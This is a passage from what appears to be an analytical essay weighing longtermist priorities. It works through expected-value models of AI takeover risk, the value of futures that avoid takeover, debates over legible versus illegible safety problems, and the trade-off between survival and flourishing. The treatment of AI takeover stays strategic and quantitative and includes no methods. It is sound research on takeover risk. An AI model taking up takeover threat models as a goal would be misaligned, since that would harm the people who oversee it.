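K is still highest in 2035 for both authors, which matters to anyone choosing a date to plan for. But 2035's advantage over 2045 is 62% to 75%, not the 58% to 93% that Forethought gives, so the authors agree more closely than the note suggests.

They disagree much more about the level of K. For 2035, Taylor's K is about four times MacAskill's. Most of the gap comes from the row for good-enough values, where Taylor's 65% is 3.3 times MacAskill's 19.5%. Taylor is also more optimistic about reflection and aggregation, by a factor of 1.3, and slightly more pessimistic about concentration of power and other catastrophes. If MacAskill used Taylor's 65% and kept the other three figures, MacAskill's K would rise from 0.068 to 0.227.

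The low figure comes partly from the number of people in charge, which worries both authors, and partly from moral philosophy. MacAskill gives some weight to the view that the standard for good-enough values is so high that only people who start out broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism would meet it. Whether that is right depends on how far people with different starting points would agree after reflection, and on how much value a future loses if they don't, so better forecasts about AI won't settle it.

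The gap also affects which improvements look most valuable. In 2035, raising the chance of good-enough values by one percentage point adds 0.0035 to MacAskill's K, more than four times as much as a point on concentration of power. The four problems differ less for Taylor, with a point on any of them adding between 0.0029 and 0.0050. Taylor's lowest probability is 55%, for the last row.

But that row contains two problems, reflection and aggregation. If Taylor had given each its own row, at 74%, the product would be the same and good-enough values would become the weakest link. Splitting or merging rows can change which link is weakest, so the ranking should not carry much weight unless each row corresponds to something people could work on.

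The calculation has a fifth factor, the chance of a near-best future if people solve all four problems. Taylor and MacAskill set it to 1 because they have no strong view on how it varies with the date. If it were actually 50% at every date, every K in the table would halve and the ratios would stay the same.

### Failures that leave something behind

Multiplying the probabilities treats every problem as a strict prerequisite, so a world that solves three of the four counts as worth nothing. Taylor and MacAskill think several of their simplifying assumptions are too strong, and this is surely one of them. A world run by well-meaning people who reflect badly could still contain billions of happy lives.

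If futures that fail at one or more of the problems are worth 0.1 on average, Taylor's K for 2035 rises from 0.275 to 0.347 and MacAskill's rises from 0.068 to 0.161. Taylor's K is then about twice MacAskill's, down from about four times. Much of their disagreement about K therefore depends on assuming that these futures are worthless.

A problem that is only partly required can stay in the product if its factor changes. Let s be the share of value that survives a failure on problem j. The factor for that problem is then:

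pj + (1 − pj) × s

MacAskill's row for other catastrophes already works roughly like this. The 3% loss for 2035 is the expected share of value lost, not simply the chance of a disaster. About half comes from extinction, and the rest from catastrophes that people survive but that might push civilisation onto a worse path or make it face the same dangers again.

If a failure destroys only part of the future's value, raising the probability of the least likely condition may not add the most value. Suppose that a world without good-enough values keeps 30% of its value. MacAskill's factor for that row in 2035 then rises from 0.195 to about 0.44, and K rises to 0.152. A percentage point on good-enough values is now worth 0.0024, while a point on reflection or aggregation is worth 0.0037. With strict prerequisites, a point on values was worth twice as much as a point on reflection. Someone deciding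 between these two problems would learn more from estimating how much value survives each kind of failure than from refining the probabilities.

### Solutions that help or harm each other

Aligned AI systems could help with all four problems, for instance by detecting new pathogens, exposing plots or finding mistakes in moral arguments. Taylor and MacAskill's probabilities should already include much of this help, because they are conditional on no takeover, and in many worlds people avoid takeover by building AI systems that do what people want. Adding a bonus for helpful AI would count the same help twice.

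A particular safety project can still change how much help people get. Suppose P is 0.90, and a method that makes AI advisers more honest raises it to 0.91. The honesty also helps people reflect, and raises the last of Taylor's figures for 2035 from 55% to 56%. The project gains 0.0073, compared with only 0.0027 from the lower risk of takeover alone.

Some people would leave most of the other problems to AI systems. A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, an essay by the computer engineer Wei Dai, argues that many philosophical problems matter only once AI is extremely capable, so aligned superintelligent systems will have to solve them anyway. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that people can't always delegate such challenges to future AI. For example, someone could stage a coup before trustworthy AI advisers exist.

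Dai doubts that AI advisers will be wise enough. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai and Moorhouse discuss whether the philosophical and strategic judgement of leading AI systems will inevitably lag behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. If it does, people may have to make permanent choices with help from AI systems that are excellent at engineering but poor at philosophy.

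Solving one problem can also make another worse. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Nielsen thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligent AI would provide and how easily people could then make dangerous technologies, whether or not any AI goes rogue.

A one-point loss in a row that looked unimportant could remove almost all the benefit of alignment work. Suppose the work raises P from 0.90 to 0.91, but makes AI useful to so many more people that the chance of avoiding other catastrophes falls from Taylor's 96% to 95%. In relative terms, P rises by 1.11% and the other factor falls by 1.04%, so the changes nearly cancel when the factors are multiplied. The work gains 0.0001 instead of 0.0027. Nobody has measured the side effect that Nielsen describes.

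### Problems that decision-makers can't see

Progress on one problem may also leave less time for the others. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers find it easy to understand, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to grasp or in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system while a legible problem looks unsolved, but they may well deploy one while an illegible problem is unsolved, because they don't know it matters.

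Leaders will delay deploying AI until the problems legible to them are solved, so solving one brings deployment forward and leaves researchers less time for the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value, much like work that makes AI more capable. Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution.

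Suppose leaders will deploy a powerful system as soon as researchers solve a legible problem. An illegible problem also has to be solved, and in each year before deployment there is a 4% chance that someone solves it. If the legible problem takes ten years, the chance of solving both before deployment is 34%. If a team solves the legible problem in seven years instead, the chance falls to 25%. The team has done harm, because leaders would have waited for a solution to the legible problem anyway.

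Several commenters doubt that leaders would wait. One points out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". Another expects competition to push companies into deploying a system even if everyone could see it had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe.

If leaders don't wait, the conclusion reverses. Suppose they will deploy in year seven whatever happens, with a 60% chance that researchers have solved the legible problem by then. The chance of solving both problems is about 15%. A team that raises the 60% to 70% does good, because it raises the chance of solving both to about 17%.

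Dai replies that the argument still works if restricted to problems that delay deployment. For most companies, Dai's examples of such problems are models that openly wish for human extinction or help terrorists build bioweapons. This restriction saves the argument but makes it much narrower. If companies would deploy powerful systems without knowing how to prevent a takeover, then work on preventing takeover doesn't make deployment happen sooner, and Dai's argument is no reason to avoid that work.

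The argument is stronger if the public does become worried enough about takeover to hold AI back. Dai thinks the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, focuses too much on takeover by misaligned systems. If someone then made a breakthrough in alignment, the public would see no reason to keep waiting, even though many less obvious problems would remain. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai's list of such problems, includes the concentration of power that could follow if AI systems coordinate much better than people do, and people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good.

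Dai also discusses Paul Christiano's counterargument that solving a legible problem can be a prerequisite for solving a less legible one. For example, researchers may need to learn how to align current models before they can align far more capable ones, so work on current models could be worthwhile even if it brings deployment forward. Dai would question how much the second problem depends on the first, and asks whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

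Another commenter worries that Dai's advice could do harm. Perhaps the problems that leaders understand are mostly the important ones, and the others are neglected for good reason. If so, following the advice would move scarce researchers from urgent work to "fruitless navel-gazing". Leaders may also come to understand more of the problems without any special effort, as more capable systems start causing visible trouble.

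Dai hopes that future AI advisers will understand the illegible problems even if today's leaders don't. But *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* concedes that this depends on the advisers' philosophical competence, which is itself a largely illegible problem.

### Surviving the centuries that follow

Taylor and MacAskill's four problems cover about a century. A civilisation that could last for millions of years must also survive each later century to achieve most of its potential value. If the risk of extinction is 1% per century, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is 37% and the chance of surviving 1,000 is about 0.004%.

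The philosopher David Thorstad uses this to argue that people who think existential risk is high should put less value on reducing it. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extends a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and *High risk, low reward* is a later version of the argument. In the simplest model, every century that humanity survives is worth v, the risk of catastrophe is r in every century, and every catastrophe is extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

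V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk per century is 20%, but nearly a thousand times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, but can't affect later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival brings v for this century and then a future with the same prospects as before, so it is worth v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. Multiplying the two gives the value of the cut:

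Gain = fr × v/r = fv

The gain from halving this century's risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. If v is the value of one more century, halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v, and halving a 2% risk adds one point to the chance of a future worth 50v, so both gain 0.5v. Even removing this century's risk completely gains only v.

In Thorstad's model, cutting risk by one percentage point is less valuable when the risk is higher. The cut gains 0.05v if the risk is 20% per century and 0.5v if it is 2%. In the formula with P and K, a point is worth the same whatever the starting risk, because K stays fixed. Thorstad's model differs because a high risk this century comes with high risks in all later centuries, which lower K.

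Thorstad allows that future centuries might be worth more than this one, because more people could live in them and live better. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, a 10% cut in a 20% risk gains 0.5v instead of 0.1v. If it grows with the square of that number, the cut gains 4.5v, or 49,950v if the risk is only 0.2% per century. Growth therefore helps optimists about risk far more than pessimists. Thorstad also considers cutting the risk by 10% in every century, which is much harder than doing it once. Without growth in value, this gains only 0.56v if the risk starts at 20%.

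Other dangers reduce the value of preventing takeover. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) divides the total risk, r, into the part that a project addresses, b, and everything else. Cutting b by a fraction f this century gains fv × b/r, where v is the value of one century. If takeover makes up half of the total risk, halving the risk of takeover gains 0.25v, while halving the total risk would gain 0.5v.

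Accounting for other existential risks can greatly raise the estimated cost of saving a year of life. Thorstad reworks a calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, in which spending $250 billion cuts the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assume that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. At the highest level of biological risk they consider, an extra year of life costs about 13 cents. The cost rises to $50 if total existential risk is 20% per century, and to $250 if the spending reduces the risk for only one century. That is more than twice what Thorstad estimates for the best global health charities.

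The usual reply is that risk won't stay constant. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, which goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, technology has made the present unusually dangerous, but the risk will fall to a very low level if humanity survives. Let N be the number of dangerous centuries, including this one, and let Vsafe be the value of a future that begins after they end. Most of the gain from cutting this century's risk is then:

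fr × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × Vsafe

The first part is the extra chance of surviving this century, and the second is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous ones. Thorstad calculates the total gain from a 10% cut if the risk is 20% in every dangerous century:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
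| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Reducing the risk now is very valuable only if the danger is short and the safety afterwards is nearly complete. For example, a person with a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend has good reason to spend heavily on surviving Saturday. If they faced the same odds every day for a year, they would almost certainly die even if they survived Saturday, and might do better to spend the money on enjoying that day.

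Thorstad's conclusion that pessimism lowers the value of reducing risk doesn't always hold in this version. When risk is cut by a given fraction, the main part of the gain grows with the risk per century, r, until r reaches 1/N, where N is the number of dangerous centuries, and then falls. With five dangerous centuries, this part of the gain is greatest when the risk is 20% per century. If this century is the only dangerous one, the same proportional cut is always more valuable when the risk is higher.

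Many people who worry about AI believe something close to that last case. They expect aligned AI to end the danger by dealing with pandemics, war and any later attempt to build a misaligned system. Thorstad examines three other reasons to expect safety, including growing wisdom and wealth, and argues that they are unlikely to support a large enough fall in risk. The argument from AI matters most for work on AI takeover, but *High risk, low reward* sets it aside in a footnote because it raises questions too difficult to settle in one paper.

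*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies to Thorstad by distinguishing recurring dangers from those that come with a single transition. An asteroid could hit Earth in any century, so the cumulative chance of a disaster grows with time. Superintelligent AI might kill everyone when it arrives, but if people get through its arrival safely, they may not face that danger again.

The reply also points out that nobody knows the level of risk. If the chance of extinction is 0.1% each year, humanity has about one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. If the annual risk is 0.01%, the chance of surviving that long is 37%. Someone who finds the two risk levels equally believable should average the chances of survival, not the risks, which gives 18%. A modest chance that the world is fairly safe therefore accounts for nearly all of the expected future.

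Aligned AI may bring lasting safety only if many other things go right. Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, breaks the case for expecting this into 18 premises. For example, the AI must be able to solve every other existential risk and keep it solved, and the long future that follows must be good, which it might not be if animals suffer on a large scale. Bernard thinks it is reasonable to have low credence in the whole case, and that someone relying on it alone may have to base their decisions on probabilities below 1%.

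If each of the eighteen premises has a 77% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true is just under 1%. At 95% each, it is 40%. But Bernard warns that the premises don't form a strict logical argument and that some may be unnecessary. Long lists like this one easily make a conclusion look too unlikely, because people tend to doubt each item separately even when the earlier items, if true, would make it much more likely.

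Permanent safety could also conflict with avoiding extreme concentration of power. An AI system able to suppress every danger forever would have enormous power, and so would anyone who controlled it. If 15 people controlled it, Taylor and MacAskill would count that as a failure on their first problem.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* guesses that there is a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. Suppose the risk this century is 20%, and that if we survive, there is a 5% chance that the risk falls permanently to 0.01% per century and a 95% chance that it stays at 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, gains 200v if the later risk falls and 0.1v if it doesn't, or about 10v on average. When a commenter asks why the guess isn't 0.5% or 50%, the author calls it a subjective judgement but feels confident that 0.5% is too low. Even at 0.5%, the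 cut would gain 1.1v, eleven times as much as if the risk were certain to stay at 20%.

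## Which futures safety work saves

Safety work makes a difference only in some possible worlds. If alignment is so easy that the work isn't needed, or so hard that no amount of it would help, the future goes the same way with or without it. So the K that matters for valuing the work is the value of the futures it would rescue. Those futures may be better or worse than the average future without takeover.

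Philip Trammell's *Which World Gets Saved* (2018) made this point about existential risk in general. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord told him they had not thought of it before.

### Peaceful and violent worlds

In Trammell's example, violence may keep declining, as the psychologist Steven Pinker expects, until people live in permanent peace. Or some anger may always remain, and people may never get below, say, one world war per century. Suppose the future is worth 0.3 if people can become peaceful and −0.3 if they can't, and that the first is twice as likely. The average future is then worth 0.1.

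An asteroid is equally likely to hit either kind of world, so deflecting asteroids saves futures worth 0.1 on average. Nuclear war is much more likely in a violent world. If nine out of ten of the wars a disarmament campaign would prevent are in violent worlds, the futures it saves are worth −0.24 on average, so the campaign does harm. Trammell compares the risk of war in this case to an electrical fuse, which turns off the lights before the house can burn down. If both kinds of future were good, preventing war would still be worthwhile, but it might deserve less effort than preventing an equally likely asteroid strike.

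The campaign does good only if there would have been a war without it, so its value depends on what the world is like in that case. This is true even though nobody will ever find out whether the campaign prevented a war.

Several commenters on the essay disputed the example. One pointed out that much of the risk of nuclear war comes from accidents, which are weak evidence that people are violent. Trammell answered that a campaign disproportionately saves violent worlds if any of its work aims to prevent deliberate war, but conceded that there might not be much difference between nuclear work and asteroid deflection. Another commenter argued that a near-war shows how people behave now, but that over centuries they could change their cultures and even their biology. In this commenter's view, giving up on humanity because of a near-war would be a bit like letting a child keep a gun on the grounds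 that an accident would only prove the child had always been reckless. Trammell accepted this as a good reason not to rely on the example, but replied that the worlds a project saves could also be unusual in their technology.

A broader objection is that the value of the long-run future depends mostly on general considerations, such as that people and other agents tend to seek what makes them happier, whichever catastrophe they have just escaped. The commenter who raised this objection agreed with Trammell that someone would still have to show that this is true. The claim is hard to reconcile with Taylor and MacAskill's estimates, in which K depends heavily on who holds power and how well they reflect.

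Trammell also asks, without taking a side, whether people should count their own decision to do the work as evidence that their world is saner. A world where people bother to prevent catastrophes is probably saner than one where nobody does. This evidence would add to the value of the work under evidential decision theory, where an act's value depends partly on what it indicates about the world, but not under causal decision theory, where it depends only on what the act brings about.

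### A well-run world and a badly run one

MacAskill and Trammell later put numbers on the idea. They imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run:

| | Well-run world | Badly run world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of existential catastrophe | 2% | 38% | 20% |
| Value of the future if people avoid it | 19% | 1% | 10% |

Now suppose that someone averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The chance that the world was well run and heading for catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. The chance that it was badly run and heading for catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.19. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the probability that this world is badly run:

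0.19 / (0.19 + 0.01) = 95%

The expected value of the rescued future is then:

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.019

K has fallen from 10% to 1.9%, so cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.00019 of the best feasible future, about a fifth of the 0.001 it seemed to be worth.

The true gap is slightly larger, because the 10% is an average over both worlds, whether or not people survive in them. K is the value of the future given that people avoid catastrophe. Well-run worlds make up 61% of the worlds where they do, so K is about 12%. Someone who estimates K by picturing a typical surviving world would therefore value the one-point cut at more than six times what it is worth.

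Both shifts have the same cause. In Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse and Carlo Leonardo Attubato expect survival and a great future to go together because competence helps with both. Competent worlds are therefore common among all the worlds that survive, but rare among those that safety work saves.

MacAskill and Trammell add in a footnote that the future that safety work saves could even have negative value when the average future is good. Worlds with a high risk of catastrophe may also be worlds where people make terrible threats or cause astronomical suffering. A world in great danger this century will also probably be in danger again, which can make saving it worth much less. In Thorstad's simplest model, a future that gets through this century is worth 5v if the risk per century is 20% and 500v if it is 0.2%, where v is the value of one century. If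 the two risks are equally likely, multiplying the average risk reduction by the average value of the future suggests that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 2.55v. The cut is actually worth 0.1v in either case, so the estimate is about 25 times too high.

### The covariance rule

The general rule covers any number of possible worlds. Let ΔP be the amount by which the work raises the chance of avoiding takeover in a particular world, and K the value of that world's future if there is no takeover. With T set to 0, the gain in that world is ΔP × K. Averaging over all the worlds, weighted by their probabilities, gives:

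Gain = average ΔP × average K + covariance of ΔP and K

The covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. In each world, each quantity differs from its own average by some amount, and the covariance is the average across worlds of the product of those two differences. It is negative if the work cuts risk most in the worlds with the worst futures.

Suppose a project removes a twentieth of the risk in each of MacAskill and Trammell's two worlds. It cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points in the well-run world and 1.9 points in the badly run one, an average of one point. The product of the averages is 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001. In the well-run world, ΔP is 0.009 below its average and K is 0.09 above its average, while in the badly run world ΔP is 0.009 above and K is 0.09 below. The covariance is therefore −0.00081. Adding it to the product of the averages gives a gain of 0.00019,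 as before.

The example assumes that safety work removes the same share of the risk in both worlds. In the footnote where they derive the 95%, MacAskill and Trammell set the probability of an averted catastrophe in each world equal to that world's risk, which is right only under this assumption. If a project instead cut the risk by one percentage point in both worlds, the covariance would be zero, and so would the correction. Asteroid deflection is like this, since an asteroid is as likely to hit a well-run world as a badly run one.

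*Is Flourishing Predetermined?* suggests another possibility. In Forethought's model, a given amount of effort always moves the log-odds of success by the same amount. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are their logarithm.) If p is the chance of success, the effort raises it by an amount proportional to p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is 50% and tiny when p is near 0 or 1. Each project in the table below cuts the risk by one point on average:

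| What the project does | Cut in well-run world | Cut in badly run world | Value of the futures saved | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the same share of the risk | 0.1 points | 1.9 points | 1.9% | 0.00019 |
| Moves the log-odds equally | 0.15 points | 1.85 points | 2.4% | 0.00024 |
| Cuts the risk by the same number of points | 1 point | 1 point | 10% | 0.00100 |
| Works mainly in the well-run world | 1.9 points | 0.1 points | 18.1% | 0.00181 |

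The last project does more than nine times as much good as the first. It might be a safety test that works only if companies run it honestly and governments act on the results, which they would do mainly in a well-run world. But the well-run world has only two points of risk, so projects like this soon have none left to remove.

The log-odds model also implies that the correction could disappear if the badly run world faced a much higher risk. At a risk of 98%, p × (1 − p) is the same as at 2%, so the same effort would reduce the risk by the same small amount in both worlds. Safety work doesn't necessarily save the worlds in the most danger, because the risk in some of them may be too high for it to change much.

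Forethought recommends planning as if the other factor will turn out well, given a choice. A project that cuts the risk by 0.2 percentage points only in the well-run world gains 0.00019. A project that cuts it by 1.9 percentage points only in the badly run world gains half as much, even though it reduces the risk by more than nine times as much on average.

Some work may improve the worlds it saves. In the discussion of *Which World Gets Saved*, a commenter recommends "moral circle expansion", or getting people to care about a wider range of beings. Trammell replies that this would reduce existential risk only if it made people more compassionate, so the worlds it saved would be disproportionately good. Similarly, a safety project that works by making governments more competent would probably save better futures than one that patches a single model.

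### When danger and value rise together

A high risk of takeover doesn't always mean a less valuable future if takeover is avoided. In MacAskill and Trammell's own counterexample, the best possible algorithms are extremely efficient, so AI systems reach dangerous abilities faster and takeover becomes more likely. But a civilisation with those algorithms could also create more value with each unit of computation. The worlds where takeover is most likely would then also lose the most value if it happened.

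For example, suppose that very efficient algorithms are equally likely to be possible or impossible. If they are possible, the risk of takeover is 30% and the future without it is worth 0.3. If they are impossible, the figures are 10% and 0.1. Work that removes a twentieth of the risk in both cases cuts it by one percentage point on average. Multiplying that by the average value of 0.2 gives a gain of 0.002, but the true expected gain is 0.0025, because three quarters of the takeovers the work prevents are in the more valuable world.

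This works only if both futures are measured on the same scale. If each were measured against the best outcome its own algorithms allowed, the two might get the same score, and the calculation would leave out the extra value. MacAskill and Trammell avoid this by fixing the top of the scale before they update on anything.

They think the argument from badly run worlds is stronger than this one, though they admit this is debatable. Their main reason is that they aren't sure how closely efficient algorithms are tied to either the danger or the value. Very fast progress could also make coups and hasty decisions about values more likely, as Taylor and MacAskill expect, so a world with very efficient algorithms might achieve a smaller share of its larger potential value.

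### Takeovers that people barely avert

If a future with takeover is also worth something, the gain in each world is ΔP × (K − T), where ΔP is how much the work lowers the chance of takeover, K is the value of the future without takeover, and T is its value with takeover. Both K and T should come from worlds where the work could change the outcome. A commenter on Forethought's note about human takeover proposes comparing the average world where humans control AI with the average world where AI is in control. Another replies that the relevant comparison is between worlds where people just barely solved alignment and those where they barely failed.

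The difference can be large. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, moderately difficult or very hard, and a project helps only if it is moderately difficult:

| Alignment | Risk without the project | Risk with the project | K | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 2% | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Moderately difficult | 50% | 47% | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Very hard | 98% | 98% | 0.10 | 0 |

The project cuts the risk of takeover by one percentage point on average. It changes the outcome only where alignment is moderately difficult, and there K − T is 0.14, so the project gains 0.0014. Comparing the average future without takeover, worth 0.264, to the average future with takeover, worth 0.021, would put the gain at 0.0024. That is too high because most worlds that avoid takeover are ones where alignment was easy, while most takeovers happen where it is very hard, and the project doesn't change the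 outcome in either case.

In this example, the usual estimate is too high because it assumes that the project would save a better future, and prevent a worse takeover, than it actually would. But near misses might not be relatively mild, because an AI system that almost shares human values might care about people in a distorted way that causes suffering. One of Trammell's commenters guesses that careful analysis would put less emphasis on methods that risk producing "almost aligned" AI, much as people focused on reducing suffering already recommend.

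Thinking about these borderline worlds can also change which project looks best. Another commenter on *Which World Gets Saved* considers money spent on preventing bioterrorism. If the spending prevents human extinction, somebody must have wanted to kill everyone and been able to try. In that world, defences against one biological technique may be less useful than defences against anyone who wants to cause mass harm by any means. A third commenter suggests that alignment research matters most if the problem is neither too easy nor too hard. In that case, without help, some companies would probably build misaligned systems, so researchers should also spread awareness of the dangers and build coalitions of careful developers.

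The same commenter often uses this kind of reasoning but isn't sure it has ever led to a useful conclusion. That complaint is fair when the reasoning is applied to new technologies, because people can rarely say which worlds a project would save. It matters less if the correction is as large as in MacAskill and Trammell's example, because even a rough guess at its size could change which projects a funder supports.

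### Improving the future when survival is unlikely

Improving futures without AI takeover helps only if takeover doesn't happen, so the value of this work also depends on which worlds avoid takeover. If P is the probability that a world avoids takeover and ΔK is the improvement in that world if it does, the gain is the average of P × ΔK across worlds.

One writer argued in 2026 that people who think survival is unlikely should not concentrate on making the future better. The writer accepts that, in principle, even if extinction were 99% likely, making surviving futures more than a hundred times better would do more good than removing all of the risk. But the writer thinks planning for those futures would be much harder, because they would be strange, unlike one another and cut off from anything people do now.

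Futures without AI takeover might be strange because something unusual had to happen for anyone to survive. Perhaps terrorists attacked data centres and stopped AI development, or civilisation collapsed and most knowledge was lost. Economic and political trends from before such an event would be a poor guide to what came after. Even moral beliefs might have to change. Suppose someone thinks humans may have a special quality that animals lack and machines can't copy. Survival is more likely if nobody can build machines as smart as humans, so surviving would be evidence that humans have this quality and that animals matter less. In one example, the probability that animals matter as much as humans falls from 59% to 34%.

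However, a low chance of survival makes the survivors strange only if strange worlds are more likely to survive. If every world has a 3% chance, the surviving worlds look just like the others. Suppose instead that 95% of worlds are ordinary and have a 0.5% chance, while the other 5% are strange and have a 50% chance. The overall chance of survival is still about 3%, but 84% of the survivors are now strange. The writer recognises the first possibility and gives the example of a world whose fate depends entirely on the random numbers that start a training run, where survivors would be ordinary apart from their luck. But the writer expects that on most views strange worlds would dominate among the survivors.

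Strange worlds could also differ enough that the same policy would help in some and do harm in others. A law giving governments more power over AI companies would probably improve the future if people survived because governments had heeded early warnings, but it might make the future worse if people survived only because governments had blundered into a nuclear war that ended AI development. People who disagreed about which of these worlds was more likely would disagree about whether to pass the law.

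This reduces the value of such a law but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. If the law raises K by 0.05 in 60% of surviving worlds and lowers it by 0.03 in the rest, it still raises K by 0.018 on average. Governments could also write the law to take effect only after they had met certain conditions. A low chance of survival can also make the surviving worlds more alike. If an international ban on superintelligent AI is the only way to avoid takeover, every surviving world will have one, and people can plan for it.

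The last problem is that if current policies lead to extinction, people probably survive only if something disrupts those policies, and the same disruption may undo earlier safety laws. This is a good reason to discount work that depends on particular laws or institutions. If there is an 80% chance that the disruption would erase a project's effects, the project is worth a fifth as much. The discount should be smaller for publishing research or training people, because the research and the people could still be useful under a new government.

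All three problems are less serious for pessimists who admit that they could be wrong. Forethought points out that a 50% credence in survival can reflect uncertainty about whether the danger is easy or nearly impossible to avert, rather than a belief that half of all worlds like this one would survive. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that alignment is so hard that only 1% of worlds survive, and a 10% chance that it is easy enough for 90% to survive. Their overall chance of survival is 9.9%, but alignment was fairly easy in 91% of the surviving worlds. Those worlds needn't contain any war, collapse or attack on data centres, and laws passed today could still be in force.

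The 2026 argument therefore applies mainly to people who are almost certain that ordinary worlds are doomed. If the person in the last example put the chance that alignment is fairly easy at 0.1% instead of 10%, worlds where it is fairly easy would make up only 8% of the surviving worlds. The writer has thought of several ways to improve the future in the remaining worlds, but finds none of them attractive.

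## Preventing takeover compared with improving what follows

A low K makes preventing takeover less valuable, but it also leaves more room to improve the future. If P is 0.90 and K is 0.07, removing all takeover risk gains 0.007, while raising K to 1 would gain 0.837. Nobody knows how to raise K to 1, so the choice between the two also depends on how much progress a given sum would buy on each.

MacAskill and Trammell compare preventing takeover with improving what follows by scale, tractability and neglectedness, a common way of choosing between causes. Scale is the value of solving a given share of a problem. Tractability is the share that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases those resources. An extra $1 million is a 10% increase for a field that spends $10 million a year, but only 0.1% for one that spends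 $1 billion. Multiplying the three gives the good that an extra dollar does.

Their comparison uses Surviving (S) and Flourishing (F) instead of P and K, so it covers pandemics and the worst coups as well as AI takeover.

### How much room there is for improvement

Forethought illustrates the difference in scale with S at 80% and F at 10%. Eliminating the risk to survival gains 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible gains 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the 20% risk, since 0.8 × 0.125 and 1 × 0.1 both equal 0.1.

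A simpler comparison is between one percentage point of S and one of F. The table adds Forethought's example to the three cases that MacAskill and Trammell use to show what they consider a reasonable range:

| S | F | Gain from one more point of S | Gain from one more point of F | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 0.005 | 0.0065 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.001 | 0.008 | 8 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0005 | 0.0095 | 19 |
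| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99 |

MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal proportional cuts in what is missing, which is 1 − S for survival and 1 − F for flourishing:

| S | F | Gain from cutting 1 − S by 1% | Gain from cutting 1 − F by 1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 0.00175 | 0.00325 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.0002 | 0.0072 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.000025 | 0.009025 | 361 |
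| 99% | 1% | 0.000001 | 0.009801 | 9,801 |

The second set of ratios is larger because F has a larger gap to close than S. With S at 80% and F at 10%, closing 1% of each gap raises S by 0.2 points and F by 0.9 points. The gain in F is 4.5 times as large, so the ratio rises from 8 to 36.

The proportional measure fits the framework, since tractability then means how hard it is to close 1% of each gap. But it makes the ratio depend on a ceiling that nobody expects to reach. If no realistic effort could raise F above 20%, the largest possible gain from raising it is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. This is four times the gain from removing all the risk, rather than 36 times.

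Other assumptions about what effort achieves give smaller ratios. If the same effort raises S or F by the same percentage of its current value, the gains are equal and the ratio is 1. If it raises the log-odds of either by the same amount, the ratio is 4.5. The same values of S and F can therefore give a ratio of 1, 4.5, 8 or 36, depending on the assumption.

The ratio also falls as the risk rises. Replying to a reader of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill says that with F at 10%, flourishing has the greater scale as long as existential risk is below 90%, though the argument gets much weaker at high levels of risk. At 50% risk, the proportional ratio is 9. For a 10% risk of takeover alone, the ratio is about 24 using Taylor's K of 0.275 for 2035, and about 123 using MacAskill's 0.068.

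MacAskill and Trammell settle on a ratio of roughly 100. They also think the futures that survival work saves are worse than average, which would favour flourishing further. Preventing extinction may also gain less than it seems because another civilisation might take humanity's place. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) gives better than even odds that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If that species, or the aliens who might otherwise settle this part of space, would do as well as humans, preventing extinction might be worth 75% less. This discount doesn't apply to preventing AI takeover, because the AI systems would probably take the space themselves.

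### How many people already work on each

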